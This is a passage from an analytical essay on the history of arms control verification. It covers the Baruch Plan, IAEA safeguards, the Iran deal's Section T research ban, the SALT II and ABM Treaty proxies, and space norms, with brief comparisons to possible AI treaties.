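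On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite sequence in his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), with a ban on atomic weapons first. According to a press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would destroy their stocks within three months, pass laws against violations within six, and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) objected that the ban would come without simultaneous inspection. Gromyko answered such criticism in a speech reported in *Atomic Energy Control*. He said Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because only cooperation between nations could guarantee control.

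Each sequence would have left one side vulnerable. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs, and Washington would have had a large say in when the controls were good enough to give those bombs up. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs while nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. American officials were especially unwilling to take that risk because the United States was demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe.

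The Department of Energy's history says that neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which suggest that this is slightly unfair to the Soviet side. A scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The proposal left the veto in place, so it did not meet Baruch's main demand.

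On 30 December 1946, the UN commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The plan's failure is weak evidence about whether international ownership could have worked, because one of the two parties that mattered had already decided to build the bomb.

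### Counting material instead

Under the safeguards system that states eventually built, states own their mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check them. Barnard and colleagues had called this arrangement hopeless.

The inspectors mainly check an object, the nuclear material itself. The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of this material. Bunn's *International Safeguards* puts a significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have started at the mine, but the standard agreement exempts mining and ore processing, and full safeguards begin only when the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

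Bookkeeping is limited by measurement error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an earlier finding that the agency could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. Cameras and seals help because they can detect the removal of material without weighing it.

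The agreement also makes an exception for military uses other than explosives, such as fueling a submarine's reactor. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for such a use if it promises not to make weapons with the material and tells the agency roughly how much is involved. It need not reveal anything secret about the military use.

A more serious weakness was that counting declared material does not reveal undeclared plants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the older system repeatedly missed such plants, although others discovered the weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. Iraq came close to building one while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

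The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that adds limited powers to look for activities. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to describe its uranium mines, the factories that make items such as centrifuge rotors, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They may wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can reveal that somebody has enriched uranium in a building.

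The protocol also covers some research. A state must declare government research on enrichment, reactors and other parts of the fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material, and must make a reasonable effort to report the most sensitive private research. Basic science is exempt, and weapons design is not on the list of research to be declared. The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check the declarations. It can ask to visit a declared laboratory outside a nuclear site only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and a state that cannot let inspectors in may try to satisfy them by other means.

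Baker finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol is in force. This is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts to cheat under it, and any undetected programme would be missing from the record. States with something to hide can also decline to join. Still, many more countries have had the means to build a bomb than have built one, so the advisers of 1946 were too pessimistic about national programmes. Alliances and the fear of punishment probably contributed to this restraint.

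### A ban on production that ignores stocks

Safeguards do not stop the nuclear-armed states from making more material for weapons. In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban its production. By 1996, four of the five recognised nuclear powers had announced that they had stopped, and China is thought to have stopped as well. Such a treaty would be easiest on the states that had already made the most material, just as a test ban is easiest on the states that have already run the most tests.

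The Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, but left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. It could not begin negotiating in earnest, and when its members agreed on a programme of work in 2009, Pakistan used the consensus rule to block it. Pakistan argued that a ban on future production alone would make India's lead permanent. It also feared that an exemption India had won in 2008, which let it import uranium for civilian reactors, would allow India to save its own uranium for bombs.

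Suppose one rival has 2,000 kilograms of plutonium and the other has 500. At 8 kilograms a weapon, they could make 250 and 62 weapons, a ratio of about four to one. If each added 100 kilograms a year for ten years, they could make 375 and 187, a ratio of about two to one. The state with less plutonium therefore has a reason to delay the ban, even if it would welcome one later.

Including the stocks would meet this objection but would turn a production ban into a disarmament treaty. States would have to disclose how much material they hold, which some keep secret, and those with the most would face pressure to give some up. The dispute is over whether to limit an activity, which leaves existing inequalities in place, or to limit objects, which requires specifying what each side may keep.

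Verification is difficult but not the main obstacle. Besides checking production plants' records, inspectors could estimate a plutonium sample's age. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and freshly purified plutonium contains almost no americium. After 5 years, the sample has roughly 0.3 atoms of americium for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, and after 30 years it has more than three. However, purifying old plutonium again removes the americium, so a state that had done this would wrongly appear to have produced the plutonium recently. Inspectors would also need samples of weapons material, which can reveal something about a warhead's design.

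### Section T

The closest precedent for an international ban on research is a short part of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. In exchange for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, records Iran's promise never to "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Section T of the deal's first annex made part of that promise more specific. It prohibited four kinds of work:

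- designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
- work on systems that set off explosives at many points at once, which a bomb can use to squeeze its core
- work on high-speed and flash X-ray cameras suitable for studying such explosions
- work on neutron sources driven by explosives, which can start a bomb's chain reaction

The explosives and cameras have civilian uses, so Iran could ask the deal's joint commission to approve them for a non-nuclear purpose, under monitoring. The deal made no such exception for computer models of a bomb. The approval requirement resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal approach, because using equipment suitable for developing a bomb without approval would be a breach whatever Iran said it was for.

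Iran modelled implosion, compression and nuclear yield on computers until 2009, according to IAEA findings reported in Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*.

None of the four activities requires nuclear material, so bookkeeping and dust samples would not reliably reveal them. Iran also agreed not to study reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel, for at least 15 years. That ban was much easier to check because the research requires highly radioactive fuel and heavily shielded rooms called hot cells, and the deal limited the size of the hot cells Iran could build.

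### Could anyone check it?

In September 2017, IAEA head Yukiya Amano told Reuters that "our tools are limited" for Section T and that more clarification from the deal's parties would help. He added that Russia had a different view. Russia had long worried that the agency would expand into disarmament, and did not want it to develop new tools for this purpose. Opponents of the deal took Amano's remarks as evidence that nobody was verifying Section T.

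Blanc (2017), who had helped carry out the deal at the State Department, replied in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* that the IAEA had a clear mandate to verify all of Iran's nuclear commitments and had reported that it was doing so. The agency reportedly believed it could do 90–95% of this work under the Additional Protocol. For the rest, it could demand access to any site, military or civilian, and a refusal could eventually bring back UN sanctions. Blanc added that nobody had made a credible charge that Iran was doing the prohibited work, and that hostile American officials would have publicised any evidence.

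Blanc is right about the legal powers, but the 90–95% measures how much of its task the agency had the authority to do, not its chance of catching a violation. An inspector with the right to enter a university still needs a reason to choose it, and then has to find the right file among thousands. The lack of evidence is also less reassuring for computer modelling than for a large explosives site. American intelligence held that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, including the kinds of work in Section T, but the IAEA concluded that some modelling continued for six more years. The two may have defined "programme" differently, but their disagreement suggests that such work is hard to detect.

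IAEA technical staff reportedly wanted a declaration of Iran's past work and equipment, as a baseline, and detailed specifications for suspicious equipment, but the deal provided neither. Blanc thought that any declaration would be incomplete and misleading. He also feared that a list of specifications would in effect permit equipment just below its thresholds. This second objection holds only if the list defines what counts as a breach. Section T could have used a list only to guide inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

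Critics made a stronger case on computer modelling. In 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* argued that such modelling is valuable for weapons work and easy to hide behind cover stories that outsiders struggle to assess. The institute alleged that Iran had probably broken the ban since 2016.

By contrast, the deal's limit on enriched uranium was a fixed quantity. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) gives it as 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. Iran threatened in May 2019 to exceed the limit, and in July inspectors confirmed that it had, without needing to establish what the uranium was for.

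### The end of the deal

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept to the limits at first, then abandoned them in steps. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which removed the tools on which the 90–95% estimate depended. Section T still formally applied, but the IAEA had lost most of its means of asking about the activities it covered.

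By June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than nine significant quantities, though Iran would probably have enriched it further before using it in a weapon. That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Israel also killed nuclear scientists. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, accused Iran of breaking it and used its procedure to bring back UN sanctions in September. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as unlawful. On 18 October 2025, the day Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended. The two sides disagreed about which UN resolutions were in force, but neither treated the 2015 limits as still operating, so Section T had lapsed in practice by the end of 2025.

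### What a partly verified research ban can do

Section T's clearest benefit was legal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, but lawyers disagree about how early manufacture begins. A state with a bomb simulation on its computers could argue that it had made nothing and that the IAEA, which deals mainly with nuclear material, had no right to ask about it. Section T made the simulation itself a breach, so the agency could ask about it without first showing that Iran intended to build a weapon. Iran would then have had to deny the work or explain it.

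The ban could also give useful warning of a weapons program, but only if somebody noticed Iran violating it. Inspectors on routine visits were unlikely to detect violations, at least those involving computer work. Spies, defectors and stolen documents were better sources, and governments have often had access to them. A tip from such a source could arrive years before a bomb, which is an advantage over waiting for uranium to go missing. But early evidence is also easier to deny, and a government may not want to reveal how it got the information.

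Treating a lack of findings as proof of compliance can create false comfort. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is secretly modelling a bomb, and inspectors would find evidence of this only 10% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 18% (0.18 / 0.98). If they were instead looking for a large explosives site that they would find 60% of the time, finding nothing would reduce the chance from 20% to about 9% (0.08 / 0.88). If inspectors covered both searches with a single statement that they had found no violation of Section T, they would hide this difference.

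A research ban that can be broken in secret is tolerable if it is backed by another limit that is easier to verify. While Iran's uranium was scarce and closely inspected, Iran could not turn a secret weapons simulation into a bomb without a second, more visible violation. Once it had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, weapons work was one of the few steps left before a bomb. The research ban then mattered more than at any time since 2015, but inspectors had lost most of their power to check compliance. A ban on AI research would lack the protection of a second limit unless chips could be kept scarce and closely inspected, as Iran's uranium once was.

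## Treaty rules that infer weapons from observed activity

Outsiders can observe almost nothing of a state's computer modelling of a bomb, and little more of the warheads under a missile's nose cone. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union partly solved the warhead problem by agreeing that a visible act or feature, such as a flight test, would stand in for something the other side could not see. Such a sign is an *observable proxy*. It combines the two approaches to arms control, because the treaty still caps weapons, but a state's past conduct determines which weapons count toward the cap. A ban on nuclear explosions hardly needs a proxy, because explosions produce signals that other states can detect.

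Launchers were an early proxy for weapons. The Congressional Research Service (1982) attributed SALT I's focus on launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly to what each side could monitor. Satellites could photograph a silo but not a missile in a warehouse. However, a ceiling on launchers left each side free to put more warheads on each missile. In November 1974, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 1,320 systems with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Negotiators then needed a way to count these systems.

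### One test counts for the whole type

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979. Under the text published by the American Presidency Project, once a state had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if the state had also tested the type with a single warhead. The same rule applied to launchers. Each side could have up to 820 launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs.

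Suppose a state has three types of land-based missile:

| Missile type | Launchers | Launchers whose missiles really have MIRVs | Launchers the treaty counts as MIRVed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, tested with MIRVs | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| **B**, tested with MIRVs once | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| **C**, tested only with one warhead | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,200 | 600 | 900 |

Before the test of type B, the state's count was 500. One flight of about half an hour raised it to 900, so the state would have to dismantle or convert 80 launchers, even though only 600 actually have MIRVs. The rule overcounts on purpose. Inspectors don't have to look under nose cones, and a state that tests a new arrangement for the first time may have to give up many launchers.

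SALT II also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had flight-tested on that type by 1 May 1979. For the largest Soviet missile, the limit was ten. A missile can rehearse a release by manoeuvring as if to drop a warhead, so the negotiators counted each such manoeuvre as a warhead, whether or not the missile released one.

In some cases the proxy would have been ambiguous, so the negotiators stipulated how to count the launchers. At the Soviet missile fields of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for MIRVed missiles, so SALT II counted every silo there as MIRVed. Any launcher that either side later built or substantially altered had to be identifiable from the outside as one kind or the other.

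SALT II never entered into force. PNND, a network of parliamentarians, says that both countries adhered to it throughout the 1980s, but the United States openly exceeded one of its ceilings in November 1986 by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. Later treaties kept its method of counting weapons based on what a state had tested. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles treated all missiles of a type as weapons once a state had tested one for delivering weapons (Los Angeles Times, 1987). START I credited each new type of missile with the most warheads its owner had flown on it (State Department, *START Treaty*).

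### Aircraft and encrypted test data

Aircraft were harder to classify because a bomber and a tanker can share an airframe. SALT II exempted an aircraft of a bomber type if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites that showed it could not do a bomber's job, such as a tanker's lack of bomb-bay doors. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Existing heavy bombers without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those that carried them, even if the difference did not affect what the aircraft could do.

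The two sides found no proxy for the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber. American officials feared it could reach the United States, but the Soviet Union said it was a medium-range aircraft. Brezhnev gave President Carter a written promise not to extend its range, including by refuelling in flight, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Analysts could roughly check the production rate, but the United States mostly had to trust the promise about range.

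Counting by flight test also requires each side to observe the other's tests. A missile in flight radios measurements to its engineers, and a rival who listens can learn about the missile's weight and how it releases warheads. SALT II let each side encrypt these signals except when doing so "impedes verification" of the treaty. This exception was badly designed because the listening side had to argue that data it could not read was needed to verify compliance. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule. START I avoided this problem by banning nearly all encryption of the signals and requiring each side to hand over its recordings of them.

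### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Each side could defend two areas, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors in each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* describes a concern that either side might evade the limit by upgrading its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads. Nobody could see such an upgrade from outside, so Article VI forbade testing other missiles, launchers and radars "in an ABM mode" as well as giving them this capability.

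The treaty did not define the phrase. In April 1972 the American delegation listed events it would count as such tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). These included flying an interceptor against a target that moved like a long-range missile, and flying an interceptor higher than any aircraft it was meant to shoot down.

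The two sides agreed on a definition only six years later, in the *Agreed Statement* (1978) of the Standing Consultative Commission, where they discussed compliance. Under this definition, an interceptor met the test if an ABM radar guided it against such a target, even if it missed. The definition omitted the American criterion about altitude.

The definition also had to exempt lawful radars that track missiles, such as those used for early warning or for following objects in space. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) added that a missile passing through a radar's field of view did not by itself make the radar's operation an ABM test. Each exemption prevented false alarms but also gave a violator another innocent explanation to offer.

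Radars were the best early sign of a nationwide missile defence because they are huge and take years to build. But both sides also needed large radars to warn them of an attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. A radar there can see missiles approaching but is poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior, and an enemy could easily destroy it. Satellites could check its position and the direction it faced.

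A further rule applied to other large, electronically steered radars. Their average power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million, so a radar that emitted 30 kilowatts from a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt, so the rule again depended partly on a radar's purpose.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

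In 1983, American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. It faced northeast, across Soviet territory. An early-warning radar would have been illegal there, but the Soviet Union said this one was for tracking objects in space.

The radar's location had raised suspicion under the treaty's location rule, but location alone could not disprove the Soviet explanation. American officials pointed out that the radar closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and would fill a gap in those radars' coverage. By December 1986, a Soviet official had privately conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty.

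In *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a memorandum to the Soviet leadership, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) made a counter-charge over American radars in Greenland and Britain. The counter-charge had some merit, since neither place is on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising older radars. They suggested that, as a last resort, the Soviet Union could offer to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

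The United States refused to trade, and said at a 1988 review of the treaty that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In October 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Workers began taking the radar down in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990)).

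The breach was real, but the radar was probably not part of a nationwide defence. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, who say the military chose the inland site to save money. A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had terrible weather and lacked the infrastructure for construction. Former insiders have some reason to prefer an innocent motive, but American visitors in 1987 also found that the buildings had ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast. The radar's location, which the treaty used as a proxy, was therefore evidence of a violation but did not show the danger that the rule was meant to prevent.

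### What "develop" and "test" covered

The ABM Treaty's bans on conduct caused a longer dispute. Article V forbade the parties to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included work on lasers and other space-based weapons. In October 1985 his administration announced that Article V did not stop either side from developing and testing defences that used new technology.

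This "broad interpretation" relied on two passages. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The administration read this as a complete list, which would leave lasers out. An agreed statement to the treaty says that if systems based on "other physical principles" are created in the future, the parties will discuss limits on them. This provision seems odd if the treaty already bans developing such systems. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued on such grounds that the text was at best ambiguous and clearly treated advanced technologies differently.

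The traditional reading has better support. The word "currently" suggests that the list gives examples, and states could lawfully create new systems at fixed sites on land, where the treaty allowed development and testing. In 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov had agreed that the ban on mobile systems covered future types of components, and in 1972 the US defence secretary told the Senate that it covered lasers in space. All but one of the senior American negotiators rejected the new reading. From 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that the traditional reading did not allow.

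But even under the traditional reading, it was unclear where research ended. The negotiators had allowed research because they could not verify a ban on it. They understood development to begin when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing, but they never agreed on a formal definition, or on how capable a device had to be to count as a "component". An experimenter could therefore put a sensor in space and claim that it was not a component because it was too weak to replace a radar.

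At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to confine the American missile-defence programme to the laboratory. Reagan insisted on freedom to test, and the talks on deep nuclear cuts collapsed. Limiting work to the laboratory would have been a clearer rule than the treaty's limit on what countries could "develop", because outsiders can often see outdoor tests, but it would also have stopped experiments that the treaty allowed. The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001 and left the following June.

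### What makes a good proxy

O'Neill's measure of evidence also works for proxies. If 95% of banned weapons and 5% of lawful work produce a sign, its ratio is 19, the same as for the alarm in the earlier example. If cheats learn to avoid the sign half the time, the ratio falls to 9.5. If instead half of all lawful work starts to produce the sign, the ratio falls to 1.9, which makes the sign nearly worthless as evidence.

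A proxy should therefore be *hard to avoid*. Flight tests met this standard well, because few generals would rely on a warhead-release system that had never flown. Launchers met it less well, because a state could keep spare missiles and reload its silos. SALT II tried to prevent this by banning rapid-reload systems and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites. A state can also avoid flight tests if it moves a proven release system to another type of missile and accepts the risk of not testing the combination.

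Signs that clear an object of suspicion should be hard to fake. Removing a tanker's bomb bay is strong evidence because the owner can no longer use the plane as a bomber. A cosmetic difference is weaker evidence, since the owner gives up almost nothing by making it. The United States marked its B-52s that carried cruise missiles with rounded fairings where the wings met the body, but a B-52 could have carried the missiles without them.

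Lawful work should *rarely produce the sign* that a rule treats as evidence of a weapon. Cruise missiles fell far short of this condition. Huisken's study of their role in SALT II starts from the difficulty that nobody can reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or type of warhead by inspecting it, watching its tests or noting what carries it. A short-range conventional missile can therefore look like a long-range nuclear one. Defences against short-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty allowed, caused similar trouble. The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* predicted that tests of an airborne laser might divide the treaty's supporters. It expected some to object that all missiles travel relatively slowly just after launch, so nobody could tell a lawful defence against short-range missiles from a prohibited one against long-range missiles.

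Finally, the proxy must stay *stable as technology changes*. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile, and defined "new" mainly by a difference of more than 5% in length, diameter or weight, or by a change in fuel or the number of stages. A state could therefore greatly improve a missile's guidance without making it a new type. The 1978 definition of an ABM test assumed that a radar would guide the interceptor, and left interceptors without radar guidance for later discussion. The Acronym Institute records that in 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet states signed statements separating lawful defences from ABM systems partly by speed, but the statements never took effect. Computing thresholds for AI have the same weakness. Baker notes that states would have to update them as more efficient algorithms reduce the computation that dangerous systems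 need.

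## Norms of conduct in outer space and cyberspace

States often can't agree on what counts as a weapon in orbit or in computer networks. SALT II's negotiators argued about how to count missiles with several warheads, but they didn't dispute that the missiles were weapons. A satellite with a robotic arm that drags dead satellites out of orbit could do the same to a working one. Companies use a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder and find holes in their own networks, while criminals and government hackers use pirated copies to break into other people's networks.

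*Norms for Outer Space* (West and Azcárate Ortega, 2022) distinguishes dual-use satellites, such as those used for navigation, from *dual-purpose* ones, which do a harmless job but could also attack other satellites. A state can also attack a satellite from the ground by damaging it with a laser, jamming its signals or hacking its computers.

Software is even harder to limit as an object. A ceiling on warheads can work because each extra warhead takes money and material to make, whereas copying a program costs nothing. An inspector who found one copy would learn little about how many others existed or what their owners meant to do with them.

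### A ban on placing weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit but allows other weapons there. Bower and Lantis (2023), in *Contesting the heavens*, trace the long attempt to close this gap. China and Russia proposed a ban in 2002, soon after the United States announced it would leave the ABM Treaty. They submitted a draft treaty in 2008 and a revised one in 2014. Under these drafts, the parties would promise not to place any weapon in orbit or on a celestial body, and not to threaten or use force against objects in space.

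China and Russia mainly feared American interceptors in orbit that could destroy their nuclear missiles shortly after launch. Such a defence might leave them unable to retaliate, and they would probably respond by building more missiles. Their best argument is that states find it much easier to give up weapons nobody has deployed than to dismantle ones their armed forces rely on, as the Antarctic Treaty suggests. Only a binding promise would reassure a rival whose deterrent was at stake.

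The United States replied in 2008 that nobody could define a space weapon. Its best argument was that the draft did too little about missiles fired from the ground, which it considered the most urgent threat to satellites. In January 2007, China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile and scattered more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris. The draft would have forbidden China to attack an American satellite in this way, but not to build the missiles and keep them ready. It would also have allowed states to develop orbital weapons and store them on the ground, so a state could have built 50 interceptors lawfully and launched them in a crisis.

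The American position on verification was less consistent. The United States criticised the draft for having no binding verification measures, but also said verification was unrealistic and rejected an offer to negotiate the measures later. China and Russia conceded many of the draft's faults and said negotiators could fix them, but the United States proposed no amendments. China and Russia were also cautious. They kept the draft in the Conference on Disarmament because its consensus rule gave them, like the United States, a veto.

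### Rules of responsible behaviour

Western governments have preferred to set norms for what states may do in space, regardless of the technology they use. In December 2020 the UN General Assembly adopted a British resolution on "responsible behaviours" by 164 votes to 12. A year later it voted 150 to 8 to set up a working group on the subject.

The best argument for limiting conduct in space is that radars and telescopes can show where a satellite goes, even when nobody can tell what it is for. A rule might require a state to give notice before its satellite came within 50 kilometres of another state's. A satellite approaching at 5 metres per second would take almost three hours to cover that distance, which would give the other state time to ask questions or move its own satellite. At 500 metres per second it would take only 100 seconds, so the rule would also have to limit speed. Nobody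 would have to decide whether the approaching satellite was a repair craft or a weapon. Rules on conduct can also cover jamming from the ground, which a ban on placing weapons in orbit would not.

Some supporters of norms don't see them as a substitute for limits on weapons. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian institute, argued in its *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* (2022) that the two complement each other, partly because an arms race is itself a kind of behaviour. West and Azcárate Ortega call norms a necessary start but insufficient on their own. They cite the Soviet Union's 1983 promise not to launch anti-satellite weapons as long as others did not station such weapons in space. Neither superpower tested these weapons between 1985 and 1988, but the United States then dropped its own restrictions because it suspected the Soviets of developing lasers that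 could attack satellites.

### Whose freedom of action?

Critics say that the United States promotes norms of behaviour because such norms leave it free to do what it likes. Bower and Lantis make this case from hundreds of official documents dating from 2000 onwards. They say American diplomats first denied that space had an arms race to prevent, then attacked the draft treaty, and finally offered voluntary measures to draw support away from it. The United States did not even join a voluntary code of conduct proposed by the European Union, which one senior American diplomat called "too restrictive". In *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS*, a paper on preventing an arms race in outer space, Reitmann (2025) agrees that the United States partly wanted to keep its options open on missile defence.

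The documents are good evidence that four administrations, from both parties, resisted binding limits, but weaker evidence that American support for norms was only a tactic. Bower and Lantis say that it would count against their theory if the United States proposed norms that explicitly changed the existing rules. When the United States renounced one kind of test in 2022, they interpreted the step mostly as another attempt to limit diplomacy, though they allowed that it might signal a real shift. Their theory is hard to disprove because it can treat both refusals and concessions as resistance.

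The draft treaty served its sponsors' interests just as well, since each side wanted a limit that would restrict its rival more. The treaty would have stopped the United States from putting interceptors in orbit while letting China and Russia keep their ground-based missiles.

The United States and Russia disagreed again in the UN Security Council in 2024, after American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. In April, Russia vetoed an American and Japanese resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In May, it proposed its own resolution against all weapons in space, which failed with seven votes for and seven against. The United States called the Russian text a distraction.

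### The pledges against destructive tests

In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface straight to their targets. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed an old satellite with such a missile. The test created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. More than thirty other states have since made the same promise.

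In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to join them. China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained. These three are the only states besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and none of the three has made the pledge.

A promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests limits an activity, and outsiders can check it about as easily as a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Infrared satellites detect the launch, and radars in several countries track the debris, which may stay in orbit for years. Nobody has to inspect a missile or define a space weapon. The debris also endangers the testing state's own satellites, so a state has some reason to keep the promise even if others don't.

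The pledges cover very little, though. A state that has made one may still:

- build, deploy and use the missiles
- test them against an empty point in space, or against a ballistic missile that never enters orbit
- test weapons that are already in orbit, even destructively
- blind satellites with lasers, jam them or hack them

Another gap in the pledge is that it covers only tests. In February 2008, the United States used a ship-based interceptor to shoot down one of its own failing spy satellites. American diplomats said this was a safety measure against the toxic fuel on board, not a weapons test. A state that had made the pledge could defend shooting down a satellite in the same way, and the dispute would then be about the state's purpose.

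It is too early to credit the pledges with any restraint. States carried out four destructive interceptions between 2007 and 2021, or about one every four years. If interceptions happened at random at that rate, about a third of four-year periods would have none (e^(−4 × 4/15) ≈ 0.34), even without any pledges. The United States gave up little by pledging, because it had not destroyed a satellite since 2008.

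Reitmann suggests turning this promise into a treaty without waiting for agreement on everything else. States would choose a binding or voluntary rule for each threat. A ban on destructive missile tests may be verifiable enough to be binding, while a ban on jamming might work better as a voluntary rule because breaches would be harder to prove. This is sensible, but China, India and Russia would have to want a treaty banning the tests, and nothing in their votes suggests that they do.

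### Weapons in orbit and talks in Geneva

The working group on responsible behaviour ended in 2023 without an agreed report. The General Assembly then replaced two planned rival groups with a single one that meets for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026). The new group was meant to move beyond the choice between limiting weapons and limiting behaviour, but Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* reports that its first session, in April 2025, quickly stalled.

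By July 2026, the agenda was more concrete and included destructive acts, close approaches, self-restraint and the protection of civilian services (Reitmann, *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, 2026). In August the European Union said it wanted norms alongside future binding agreements (The Brussels Times, *EU warns of rising threats in space*, 2026). But the second year of talks ended with very little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). Jessica West, co-author of the study of norms, said the rivals seemed to be living in two different worlds.

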